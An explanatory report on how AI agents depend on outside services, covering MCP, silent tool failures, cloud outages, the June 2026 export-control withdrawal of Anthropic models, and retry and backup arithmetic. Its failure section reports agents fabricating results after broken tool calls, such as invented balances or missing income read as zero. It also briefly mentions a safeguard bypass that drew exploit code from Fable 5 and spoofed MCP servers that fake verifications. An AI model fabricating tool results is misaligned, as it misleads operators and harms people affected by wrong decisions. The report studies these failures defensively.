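# When the outside services that AI agents depend on fail, are faked or are attacked

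## How AI agents come to depend on services their operators do not control

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, or some other AI, pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions, whereas a chatbot gives one reply to one prompt. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes an agent that spots a trip in an employee's diary, contacts hotels, checks the exchange rate and the weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee the plan.

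AI agents do much of their work on other organisations' computers. Hotels and railways run their own booking systems, someone else publishes the exchange rate, and the language model itself often runs in the data centre of the company that made it. These are external services, meaning services or data sources that an agent relies on but that are run by an organisation other than the one deploying it. They can stop working, somebody can imitate them, or an attacker can flood them with traffic. The agent may then halt, or it may carry on and give a wrong answer or make a wrong decision about a person.

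### One benefit claim, step by step

A hypothetical public office pays a housing benefit to people with a monthly income below €1,500 and runs an AI agent to assess the claims. The agent relies on three external services: a language model hosted by an AI company, an identity check sold by a private firm, and an income register kept by the tax authority.

The model cannot reach the register by itself. Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, its guide for developers who build on its Claude models, puts this bluntly: the model "never runs anything on its own". What it can do is write a request for a tool, meaning a function such as a database query, a web search or sending an email. Ordinary code then carries the request out. For one claim the sequence goes like this:

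1. The office's program sends the model the claim, its instructions and a list of the available tools, with the inputs that each one needs.
2. The model plans, and replies with a request to run the identity check on a certain name and number.
3. The program runs the check and waits for the firm's reply.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model with the reply added at the end.
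5. The model reads the reply and either requests another tool or finishes.

If the identity check comes back positive, the model requests the claimant's income on the next pass, and the register returns €1,300. The model then compares this figure with the limit and requests that the program record an approval. A last pass produces a closing summary. One simple claim therefore takes four calls to the hosted model, one to the identity firm and one to the tax authority, and the office controls none of the machines that handle these calls.

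The model's only information about the claimant's income is the text of that one reply, and it has no second view of the register to check it against. The model is also the part of the system that would have to interpret any problem, so if the model itself becomes unavailable, only the office's own code can react. Even when the model does reply, it may have stopped because it finished its answer, refused, or reached the length limit, among other reasons, and Anthropic leaves it to the developer's program to tell these apart. The operator sees even less with some tools. For instance, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the customer's program receives anything.

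### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write separate code to connect each agent to each service. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that wraps a service, such as the income register, and offers it as tools that any agent following the standard can use.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread quickly. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025, when the company gave MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use,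 but use was clearly growing.

Agents also use these servers to take actions, as well as to look things up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) assembled a dataset of 177,436 public MCP tools. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), that analysis found that "action" tools, which change something in the world, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Software development accounts for 90% of MCP server downloads, so a benefits office is not a typical user.

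An MCP server is a dependency much like a third-party software library, because the behaviour of the service it wraps affects the reliability and security of whatever uses it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), which covers 1,723 applications, treats MCP servers this way. The server can also add another party. If someone other than the tax authority or the benefits office wrote it, the office depends on that author as well.

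Under European data protection law, an organisation in such a chain can be a controller or a processor. A controller decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. In the example, the benefits office is the controller, and the AI company and the identity firm would normally be its processors. The tax authority keeps the register for its own purposes, so it is also a controller. A claimant who is wrongly refused will turn to the benefits office, whichever system caused the error.

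### Interruption, impersonation and denial of service

Three threats to external services recur in what follows, all of them listed in the AEPD's guidance. Interruption means that the service stops, whether or not anyone intends harm. For example, a data centre loses power, a supplier withdraws a product, or a government orders it off the market. A service that is still running can disable an agent just as thoroughly if the provider renames a field in its replies.

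In impersonation, a false service poses as the genuine one, and the agent or its developer trusts it. A developer connecting the identity check at the benefits office might install an MCP server that a stranger wrote under the firm's name. The server could report every claimant as verified. It could also forward the firm's real answers, so that everything seems to work, and keep a copy of the data.

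A denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable by exhausting its capacity, time or budget. The attacker might flood the income register with traffic until the office's requests go unanswered. The attacker could also target the agent. Each pass through the loop uses time and money, and a tool whose replies keep leading the agent to make more calls will use up both.

When an outside service fails, is faked or is attacked, the agent either stops or continues on bad data, and any of these threats can lead to either result. If the income register goes down, for example, an agent handling benefit claims may halt and leave a claim in a queue, or it may use last year's figures from a stored copy and refuse somebody who has since lost a job. The delay can harm a claimant who has rent to pay, but staff can see the queue and work through it by hand. Nobody knows that the refusal needs reopening.

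### Loud and silent failures

The effect of a failure depends largely on how it reaches the agent. A loud failure produces an explicit signal, such as an error message or a refused connection. A silent failure looks like success: a reply arrives in the right format, but its content is out of date, cut short or wrong. Researchers use different terms for these failures. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls silent failures "quiet", and Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, call the two kinds signalled and unsignalled. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, instead distinguish timing failures, where the reply comes late or never, from content failures, where the reply is wrong or unusable. A reply that never comes is hard to classify as loud or silent, because there is no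 error signal until a program sets a deadline and reports a timeout.

In MCP, a server reports a failed tool call by adding the marker "isError: true" to its reply, along with a text for the model to read, according to Model Context Protocol's developer guide *Errors*. In the guide's example, a model requests a note that does not exist, receives an error listing the notes that do, and tries again with one of those. The programmer therefore has some control over which failures the server reports. If the income-register server's code catches a timeout and returns an empty list without the marker, the model receives a valid reply showing no income.

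A conventional program usually halts at that point, because comparing a missing number with €1,500 raises an error. A careless programmer can make missing values default to zero, but that mistake is in a line of code that someone can find, and it happens the same way every time. A language model generates text that fits its input. A confident sentence about the claimant's income may fit as well as an admission that the income is missing, and nothing in how the model works forces it to stop.

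Sethi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank account tool that returns the status "ok" but gives the balance as "#Zx!!". An honest agent reports that the account service returned an unreadable value. An agent that instead states a balance of $4,182.30, a figure with no source, is fabricating, which means asserting a wrong or unsupported result as fact. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports fabrication in 6% to 26% of test runs with a deliberately broken tool, depending on the agent. Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model reads missing data as zero. In the benefits office, that would award money to anyone whose record failed to load.

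Developers rarely tell the model what to do when a tool fails. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine production frameworks, the kits from which developers build agents, and found that none specified how to respond when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. Models can invent missing information when they call a tool as well as when they read its result. Anthropic warns in *Tool use with Claude* that a model asked about the weather with no place given might request the weather for New York. It adds that its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to ask for the missing information.

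Kraishan measured how much it matters whether a tool announces its failure. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks while the test software interfered with one tool call in most of the runs, and a separate model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Those wrong values included numbers shifted by 20% to 60%, and any upward shift of that size would put the claimant's €1,300 over the limit.

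The lower figure probably overstates the agents' ability to notice problems, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. But an agent that noticed something and wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing. The environments were simulations, and none of the six models was among the strongest on sale in late 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems. Still, the gap is wide, and Sethi and colleagues found the same split with different models. The models also caught some bad values for which nobody had written a rule, which a conventional program would miss because it checks only what its programmer thought of.

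### The arithmetic of services that must all work

Even if every failure were loud, an agent with many services would fail more often than any one of them. Availability is the share of time a service works when called. AWS's *Availability*, part of the engineering guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives the rule for hard dependencies, the services without which a system cannot function. The availability of the whole is the product of the parts:

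A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the availabilities of everything that has to work. A service that is available 99.9% of the time fails for just under nine hours a year. If the benefits office needs three such services, and its own program never fails, the overall availability is 0.999³, or about 99.7%, which means about 26 hours of failure a year. With ten services, it is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99.0%, and the agent is unavailable for roughly 87 of the year's 8,760 hours.

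The formula assumes independence, meaning that one service's failure does not change the chance of another's. Real services share data centres, networks and suppliers, so their failures can overlap. When an agent needs every service to work, overlap reduces its total downtime. If all ten services always went down together, the agent would lose only the nine hours. Eighty-seven hours is close to the worst case, in which no two failures coincide.

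A fallback, which takes over when a service fails, gives less protection if it shares a dependency with that service. AWS calculates that two independent components, each available 99.9% of the time, together reach 99.9999% availability if either can do the job. That leaves about half a minute of failure a year. But if both are in one data centre and it loses power, both fail.

The availability figures used in this calculation are also inexact. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* describes multiplying them as a rough order-of-magnitude calculation. Published percentages are often contractual commitments that providers frequently exceed, so a system built on two or three services promised at 99.99% can reach 99.99% itself. Some dependencies, such as internet routing, may have no published figure. The calculation therefore supports only the modest conclusion that, other things equal, an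 agent that relies on fewer services fails less often.

The formula also counts downtime only when somebody registers a failure. AWS defines a service as available when it performs its agreed function successfully, so returning an outdated income figure counts as downtime. A monitoring system that counts error messages will record that figure as a normal reply, which is why Kraishan advises operators to check the values that tools return as well as the errors. An error count would also show no downtime for an agent that invents an income whenever the register is down.

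## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a package of office services that includes email, calendars, shared files, video meetings and the AI assistant Copilot. On 12 November 2026 much of it stopped working for customers around the world. Exchange Online, which runs the email and calendars, was hit hardest. Microsoft dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the company's final report. That is 23 hours and 50 minutes, as much downtime as a service with 99.9% availability would have in almost three years.

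Many customers lost service for less than the full day. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reported nearly 18 hours of disruption at his own organisation. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from many internet providers, gives about the same figure. In those data, traffic fell steeply at 17:35 UTC, more than an hour after Microsoft's official start time, and began to return at about 11:20 the next morning.

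### A defect that appeared only under load

Connections to Exchange Online pass through gateway servers. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, these servers had a defect in Windows that had not yet done any harm. The defect was specific to a configuration for Exchange Online, so ordinary copies of Windows did not have it.

Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot and agents, said in a statement that Infoblox quotes that a code change in July had caused "lock contention" inside the servers. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while others wait, and a server with more processor cores can have more tasks waiting at once. Microsoft had run its load tests on less powerful machines with fewer cores, so the tests missed the problem. The code then ran for more than three months without trouble.

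Three conditions coincided on 12 November:

1. Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service, because of planned maintenance.
2. About fifteen hours earlier, traffic from Teams, the chat and meeting service, had moved automatically onto the gateway that Exchange Online uses.
3. North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft's preliminary report, reproduced in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated fault from the day before, and the final report corrected this. Microsoft judged that the three conditions together were within the normal operating range and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

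When servers began to lock up, the system redistributed their traffic to the servers that still worked. This is called failover, and it can be dangerous because it adds load to the remaining servers. If a fraction f of the servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its usual load. That is 16% more than usual with 14% of servers out, double with half out, and five times the usual load with 80% out.

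Failover works well when a fault is confined to one server, such as a broken power supply. In this outage the servers failed because of load, and failover sent more load to machines with the same defect. Engineers call this a cascading failure, in which each failure makes the next more likely. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to Office Watch.

The cascade spread across continents within minutes. Infoblox's published data show that servers in Santiago and Chicago failed first, those in most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes, and those in London, Brazil and India had failed by 17:52 UTC. Microsoft partitions its network to contain such failures, but Lamanna acknowledged that the partitions did not stop this one. Having many servers gave little protection because they shared a defect and took on each other's traffic, so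 they did not fail independently.

Rerouting had worked earlier in the year. ThousandEyes' *Why Localized Failures Go Global* describes a worldwide Microsoft 365 disruption on 2 April 2026 that lasted a little over an hour and ended when traffic took another route. So automatic failover is still worth having, but a system usually has to decide where to send traffic before anyone knows why the first servers failed.

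### Why restarting the servers did not work

Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams*, reported on the first day that Microsoft's engineers had paused other changes to the system, moved traffic away and restarted the affected servers. When the restarted servers received all the waiting traffic, they stopped responding again.

Infoblox's measurements from outside showed connection attempts rising to as much as 68% above normal for the time of day, because Outlook programs and phones kept retrying, while responses fell to about 73% below normal. If a fifth of the servers had shared that demand evenly, each would have faced about eight times its usual load. This is only a rough estimate, but an overload of that size explains how the outage could outlast its original cause. Researchers call it a metastable failure when waiting demand keeps a system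 down after the first fault has gone.

Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for a failure this broad. Its usual tools for undoing a change did not help either, since the faulty change was months old. At 07:20 UTC on Friday, engineers began rolling out a fix that restored the earlier code, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe, according to Office Watch. They applied it to large groups of servers, sometimes more than half of a region at a time. Servers restored in a large group can share the queue that a single returning server would have to handle alone.

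Webmail was back to normal worldwide by 14:17 UTC. The email backlog took longer to clear, and Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 UTC on Saturday, twelve hours after the official end of the disruption. All queued business email eventually arrived. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired and bounced, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

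### What agents lost

Microsoft names fourteen affected services, including Copilot, Teams, the file services SharePoint and OneDrive, the security product Defender, and Power Apps, which companies use to build their own business software. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) also reports that many customers could not reach Copilot.

The outage affected some services more than others. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive switched to other network paths, and Infoblox found that their traffic followed its normal daily pattern. Exchange Online could not switch "for scale reasons," according to Microsoft. Other services had problems mostly in the parts that depend on Exchange Online.

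365Fanatic records that most users could not reach their mailboxes through Outlook and that the programming interfaces to those mailboxes failed too. Agents generally use such interfaces to read and send email, so an agent that needed a mailbox or calendar in Exchange Online probably could not do its work for most of the day. An agent that only edited files in SharePoint may have been largely unaffected, unless it also had to send an email. These are inferences from which services failed, not observations of agents.

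Most of these failures would have been obvious, but late email is harder to detect. Suppose a claimant sent the benefits office a payslip on Thursday evening, a few hours before a deadline, and the office's agent checked the inbox on Friday afternoon. The mailbox would have opened normally, but the payslip might still have been in the backlog. The agent could then have read the inbox correctly and still refused the claim for lack of evidence, because the payslip had not arrived.

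The outage also weakened some security checks. Slashdot, quoting the news site Neowin, reports that the feature that removes malicious messages after delivery ran late because it lacked up-to-date threat information. Some users who opened a protected link could choose to skip the check. An agent reading affected mailboxes could have been exposed to harmful messages for longer, although the report does not indicate that any agent acted on one.

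Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began. An agent can process many cases in that time, so its operator needs to detect failures from the agent's own calls.

Microsoft denied that AI had caused the outage. Its statement of 13 November, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, called it "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" and attributed it to a problem with an earlier network upgrade. The final report, a week later, gave a different cause, a Windows defect exposed by three ordinary conditions, but this did not involve AI either. Microsoft had also posted on the first day that the high load came from missing servers, not extra traffic, which is evidence against a surge of agents having triggered the outage.

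### How three layers turn one request into 64

Retries by users' software helped to prolong the November outage, although that software did not start it. Retrying makes sense for a single program, since many faults last less than a second, but it causes trouble when several layers of software all do it.

Take an agent that looks up tomorrow's appointments while the calendar service is down. The call passes through the agent's own program, then an MCP server that wraps the calendar, and then a code library that the MCP server uses to contact the service. Each layer tries a failing call up to four times, meaning one first attempt and three retries. The library sends four requests and reports a failure. The MCP server calls the library four times, which makes 16 requests, and the agent's program calls the MCP server four times:

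4 × 4 × 4 = 64

With n layers and r tries in each, the maximum number of requests is rⁿ. Each layer's programmer set only that layer's limit of four tries, and may not know that the other layers retry. The language model can add another layer by requesting the tool again after an error. If it requests the tool four times in all, the maximum rises to 256.

The full 64 requests go out only if every one of them fails. If each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, the average number sent is

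1 + p + p² + … + p⁶³ = (1 − p⁶⁴)/(1 − p)

| Share of requests that fail | Average requests sent for one call |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

A developer who tests against a service with a few errors will hardly notice the extra traffic, because nearly all of it arrives when the service is almost completely down and least able to handle it. Real failures tend to happen together rather than independently, so an actual outage is closer to the bottom of the table.

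The 68% rise in November was far less than a 64-fold increase. But Infoblox counted connections, and one connection can carry several requests. The data also came from broadband providers, so they would largely miss agents that run in data centres. They show how ordinary mail programs behaved, but not how much traffic agents would add.

The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry, which cuts the maximum from 64 to four. The people who wrote the layers have to agree to this, and in an agent they often work for different organisations.

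Retries can also repeat an action that has already succeeded. If an email goes out but the confirmation gets lost, the retry sends the email again. A service can prevent this by giving each request a unique identifier and ignoring repeats, but not every service does.

### Longer waits, random delay and circuit breakers

Engineers have three standard ways to make retries less harmful. The first is exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. If all three layers in the calendar example do this, the 64 requests spread over at least 147 seconds instead of arriving almost together. But the number of requests stays the same, and the user waits about two and a half minutes to learn that the calendar is down.

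Backoff helps most with programs that never stop retrying. A mail program that retries every ten seconds makes 6,480 attempts in 18 hours. If the waits grow to five minutes, it makes a little over 216. But it may then stay disconnected for up to five minutes after the service recovers.

Backoff alone leaves the retries synchronised. If 60,000 agents lose their connection at the same moment and each waits exactly one minute, the service receives 60,000 requests at once. Adding a random delay of up to a minute, called jitter, spreads them out to about 1,000 a second. However, each agent waits 30 seconds longer on average, and the random timing makes bugs harder to reproduce. A service that can handle only 500 requests a second would still be overloaded, because jitter doesn't reduce the total number of requests.

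A circuit breaker does reduce the total. It is code that sits between the agent and the service and counts failed calls. After, say, five failures in a row, it "opens" and immediately rejects further calls without contacting the service. After a set time, it lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the breaker stays open for another period.

But a circuit breaker sometimes blocks calls that would have worked. A low failure threshold can turn a brief fault into a minute of refusals, while a high one lets more useless traffic through. A breaker that covers the whole service also blocks the healthy parts when only one region or mailbox has failed. If thousands of agents each have their own breaker, each agent has to fail several times before its breaker stops it, so an organisation with many agents does better to share one breaker between them.

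A circuit breaker helps an agent by making failures quick and obvious. It belongs in ordinary code, where the language model cannot override it and retry. The operator must still choose what happens while the breaker is open. The agent might stop safely, hand the task to a person or switch to another provider, but a second email provider would not have had the messages that were inaccessible in Exchange Online. A stored copy of the mailbox could help with old messages but would lack new ones, so the agent would need the copy's date.

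### The Cloudflare and Google failures

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes most of the year's large cloud outages to mundane causes such as software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Two of them started differently from Microsoft's.

In October an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, one of three zones in the company's London region. Power did not return at once because the electrical switching controller was misconfigured and failed to check both the voltage and the position of a circuit breaker. Google's databases and other services had problems for about six hours for customers including Royal Mail, HSBC and Lloyds Bank. The London outage affected many organisations because they depended on equipment in one place, while Microsoft's failure spread from server to server through redirected traffic.

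Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had a six-hour outage in February. Some of its customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare tells other networks where to send traffic for them. A cleanup job meant to withdraw unused blocks received an empty value and treated it as an instruction to withdraw every block. It withdrew about 1,100, roughly a quarter of them, before engineers reversed the change.

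Ordinary code, not a language model, treated missing data as a meaningful instruction, much as an agent might treat an empty reply from the income register as an income of zero. The effects were obvious because connections timed out, but the cause was hard to find. According to a ThousandEyes analysis cited by Haranas, customers and service providers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source. A benefits office in that position would see only that its identity check had stopped responding, and might have no contract with the company whose mistake had caused the failure.

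## The withdrawal of Anthropic's leading models in June 2026

The Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare outages were accidents. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to two language models that were working normally, because the US Commerce Department had restricted who could use them.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of organisations, for defending computer systems. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone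 that evening. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, more than 18 days later.

### An export licence for using a model

Export controls are the rules on what US companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something (*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Harvard Law Review). The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this case the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

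Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers he relied on. One allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick nevertheless applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. It covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States because the law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner on US soil as exporting it to that person's home country.

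Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

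The department could argue that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with effort. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He thinks an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use also requires evidence that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them.

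The two sides also disagreed about that evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result. A senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

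### How much warning customers had

Anthropic's customers received no formal notice. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. He recorded the last successful reply just before 9:58 pm Eastern Time, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived, and an error a minute later. He had read Anthropic's public statement by 9:01 pm, so a customer following the news that Friday evening had about an hour to react.

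This was a loud failure, because customers received an error message that Fable 5 was not available, with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect. Even so, a program that treats every error as temporary would have kept trying Fable 5 until July.

Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The benefits office would have lost access even with a better check, because it is in Europe and the department's definition of a foreign national also includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. If providers introduce such controls, a future order could cut off only foreign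 customers.

On 26 June, Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic first restored access to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The harm was probably smaller than the number of users suggests. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have moved established work to it. At least one had come to depend on it. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes its complaint that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". The same order would disrupt far more agents if it came a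 year after a model's release.

Customers could not predict when access would return, either. On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would apply, how long the decision would take and who would make it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that customers had no say in either decision.

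### The Claude outages of August 2026

Technical faults made Claude unreliable in August, and Haranas lists the outages among the ten biggest cloud failures of the year. The public status log that Anthropic (2026) keeps shows 15 incidents from 12 to 24 August, including login problems and a fault in the connections to Google's document services. An earlier incident, on 5 August, lasted longer than any of them, according to Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notices. The longest incidents were these:

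| Date in August | What was affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 7 h 8 min |
| 12 | Several models, mainly Fable 5 | 4 h 17 min |
| 14–15 | Claude services, including Fable 5 | 4 h 11 min |
| 18 | Several models, mainly Opus 5 | 2 h 12 min |
| 24 | Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and others | 2 h 46 min |

Anthropic often wrote that it had identified the cause of a fault, but in its notices from 12 to 24 August it named only one, an invalid security certificate that kept people from reaching the status page for about three hours on 14 August. Because it named no cause for the model failures, customers cannot tell whether those failures shared one. Knowing this would help them predict the next failure.

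Most of the notices describe "elevated errors", meaning that only some requests failed, so the published availability is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports 99.46% availability for its programming interface over the 90 days to 26 August, which allows for less than 12 hours of downtime. Yet the notices from 12 to 24 August alone cover about 19 hours in which some model requests failed. Anthropic presumably counts a partial failure as only a fraction of an outage. It evidently also excludes the June withdrawal, since that lasted 18 days, a fifth of the period.

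An agent's program should respond differently to a fault than to a withdrawal. Retrying a request often had a chance of working during the August faults, but it had none after the June order. Opus 4.8 could replace Fable 5 in June, but on 24 August both models returned errors at the same time. Switching to another Anthropic model can still help when only one model is affected, as on 4 August, when Sonnet 5 had errors for 40 minutes according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). When a fault affects several models, the agent has to switch providers or wait.

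### What changes when the model changes

Replacing a model can take one line of code if the new model comes from the same provider. Another provider may use a different format for tool requests, but a program can translate between the two. Differences in behaviour are harder to deal with. One model may check the claimant's identity before looking up their income, while another requests both at once and so looks up the income of somebody whose identity turns out to be false. Models also differ in whether they ask for a missing input or guess it.

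Developers also tune their instructions to a particular model by trial and error. Suppose the old model at the benefits office tended to overlook missing payslips, so a developer added the line "be strict about missing documents". Given the same line, a new model that is already strict may refuse a claim that the old one would have sent back for more evidence. Every tool would still work and no error would appear.

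Two equally accurate models can still decide the same claim differently. Suppose each model decides 4% of claims wrongly, and every claim is either approved or refused. The models would disagree on anywhere from 0% of claims, if they make the same errors, to 8%, if their errors never overlap. In an office that handles 500 claims a day, the results for up to 40 people a day would depend on which model was running.

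The office therefore needs to compare the models' decisions claim by claim, preferably on old cases where staff know the right answer. If two models disagree on a share d of claims, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n randomly chosen claims is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is about 5% when d = 1% and n = 300. So finding no disagreement in 300 claims would be fairly good evidence that the models differ on fewer than 1% of claims. The sample may miss rare kinds of claimant, and the office has to repeat the test whenever either model or the instructions change.

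Switching providers also means sending personal data to another company. A substitute that takes over halfway through a claim receives the claimant's name, income and the result of the identity check, and the office takes on legal duties for that transfer. Switching between one company's models can also change how data is handled. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days when customers use Fable 5, a requirement it introduced with that model to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

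Sometimes the provider switches models itself. When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic had added a filter against the technique described in Amazon's report. The filter also blocks harmless requests in routine coding and debugging more often than before. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older model, so a coding agent could complete one step with Fable 5 and the next with Opus 4.8. Nobody may be watching the agent when the notice arrives, so its program needs to save the notice and record which model handled each step. Otherwise, staff will not be able to find the affected decisions afterwards.

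### The arithmetic of backups

If two providers fail independently and each is down a share p of the time, both are down together p² of the time. With p = 1%:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

That cuts the expected downtime from about 88 hours a year to 53 minutes. Now suppose both providers also rely on a shared service, such as one cloud data centre, that is down a share s of the time. The agent fails whenever the shared service fails, and also when that service works but both providers are down:

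U = s + (1 − s) × p²

With s = 0.1%, U is about 0.11%, or 9.6 hours a year. The shared service accounts for more than nine-tenths of that, and a third provider hardly improves it:

| Number of providers | Yearly downtime, all independent | Yearly downtime with the shared service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 96 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.6 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |

The table assumes that switching always works. But an access key may have expired, or the second model may reject a tool description that the first one accepted. If the switch fails one time in twenty, an agent with two independent providers is down about 0.06% of the time, or five hours a year instead of 53 minutes. In an office that never rehearses the switch, it could easily fail more often.

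Physical damage can cause several providers to fail together. In March, according to Haranas, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work elsewhere. One provider's failure can also cause another's if its customers all switch to the same rival at once and overload it, much as redirected traffic brought down Microsoft's servers in November.

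Buying one model through several sellers protects a customer when one seller has an outage, but not when the model itself is withdrawn. Anthropic offers Fable 5 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer with accounts at two of those clouds could keep working if one lost power. The June order applied to the model itself, so it became unavailable from all four sellers.

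### Few providers, under one government

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the developers with a clear lead, and all three are subject to US government authority. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. Anthropic's customers could still switch to the older GPT-5.5, but these restrictions show that one government can restrict the newest models of two competitors in the same month.

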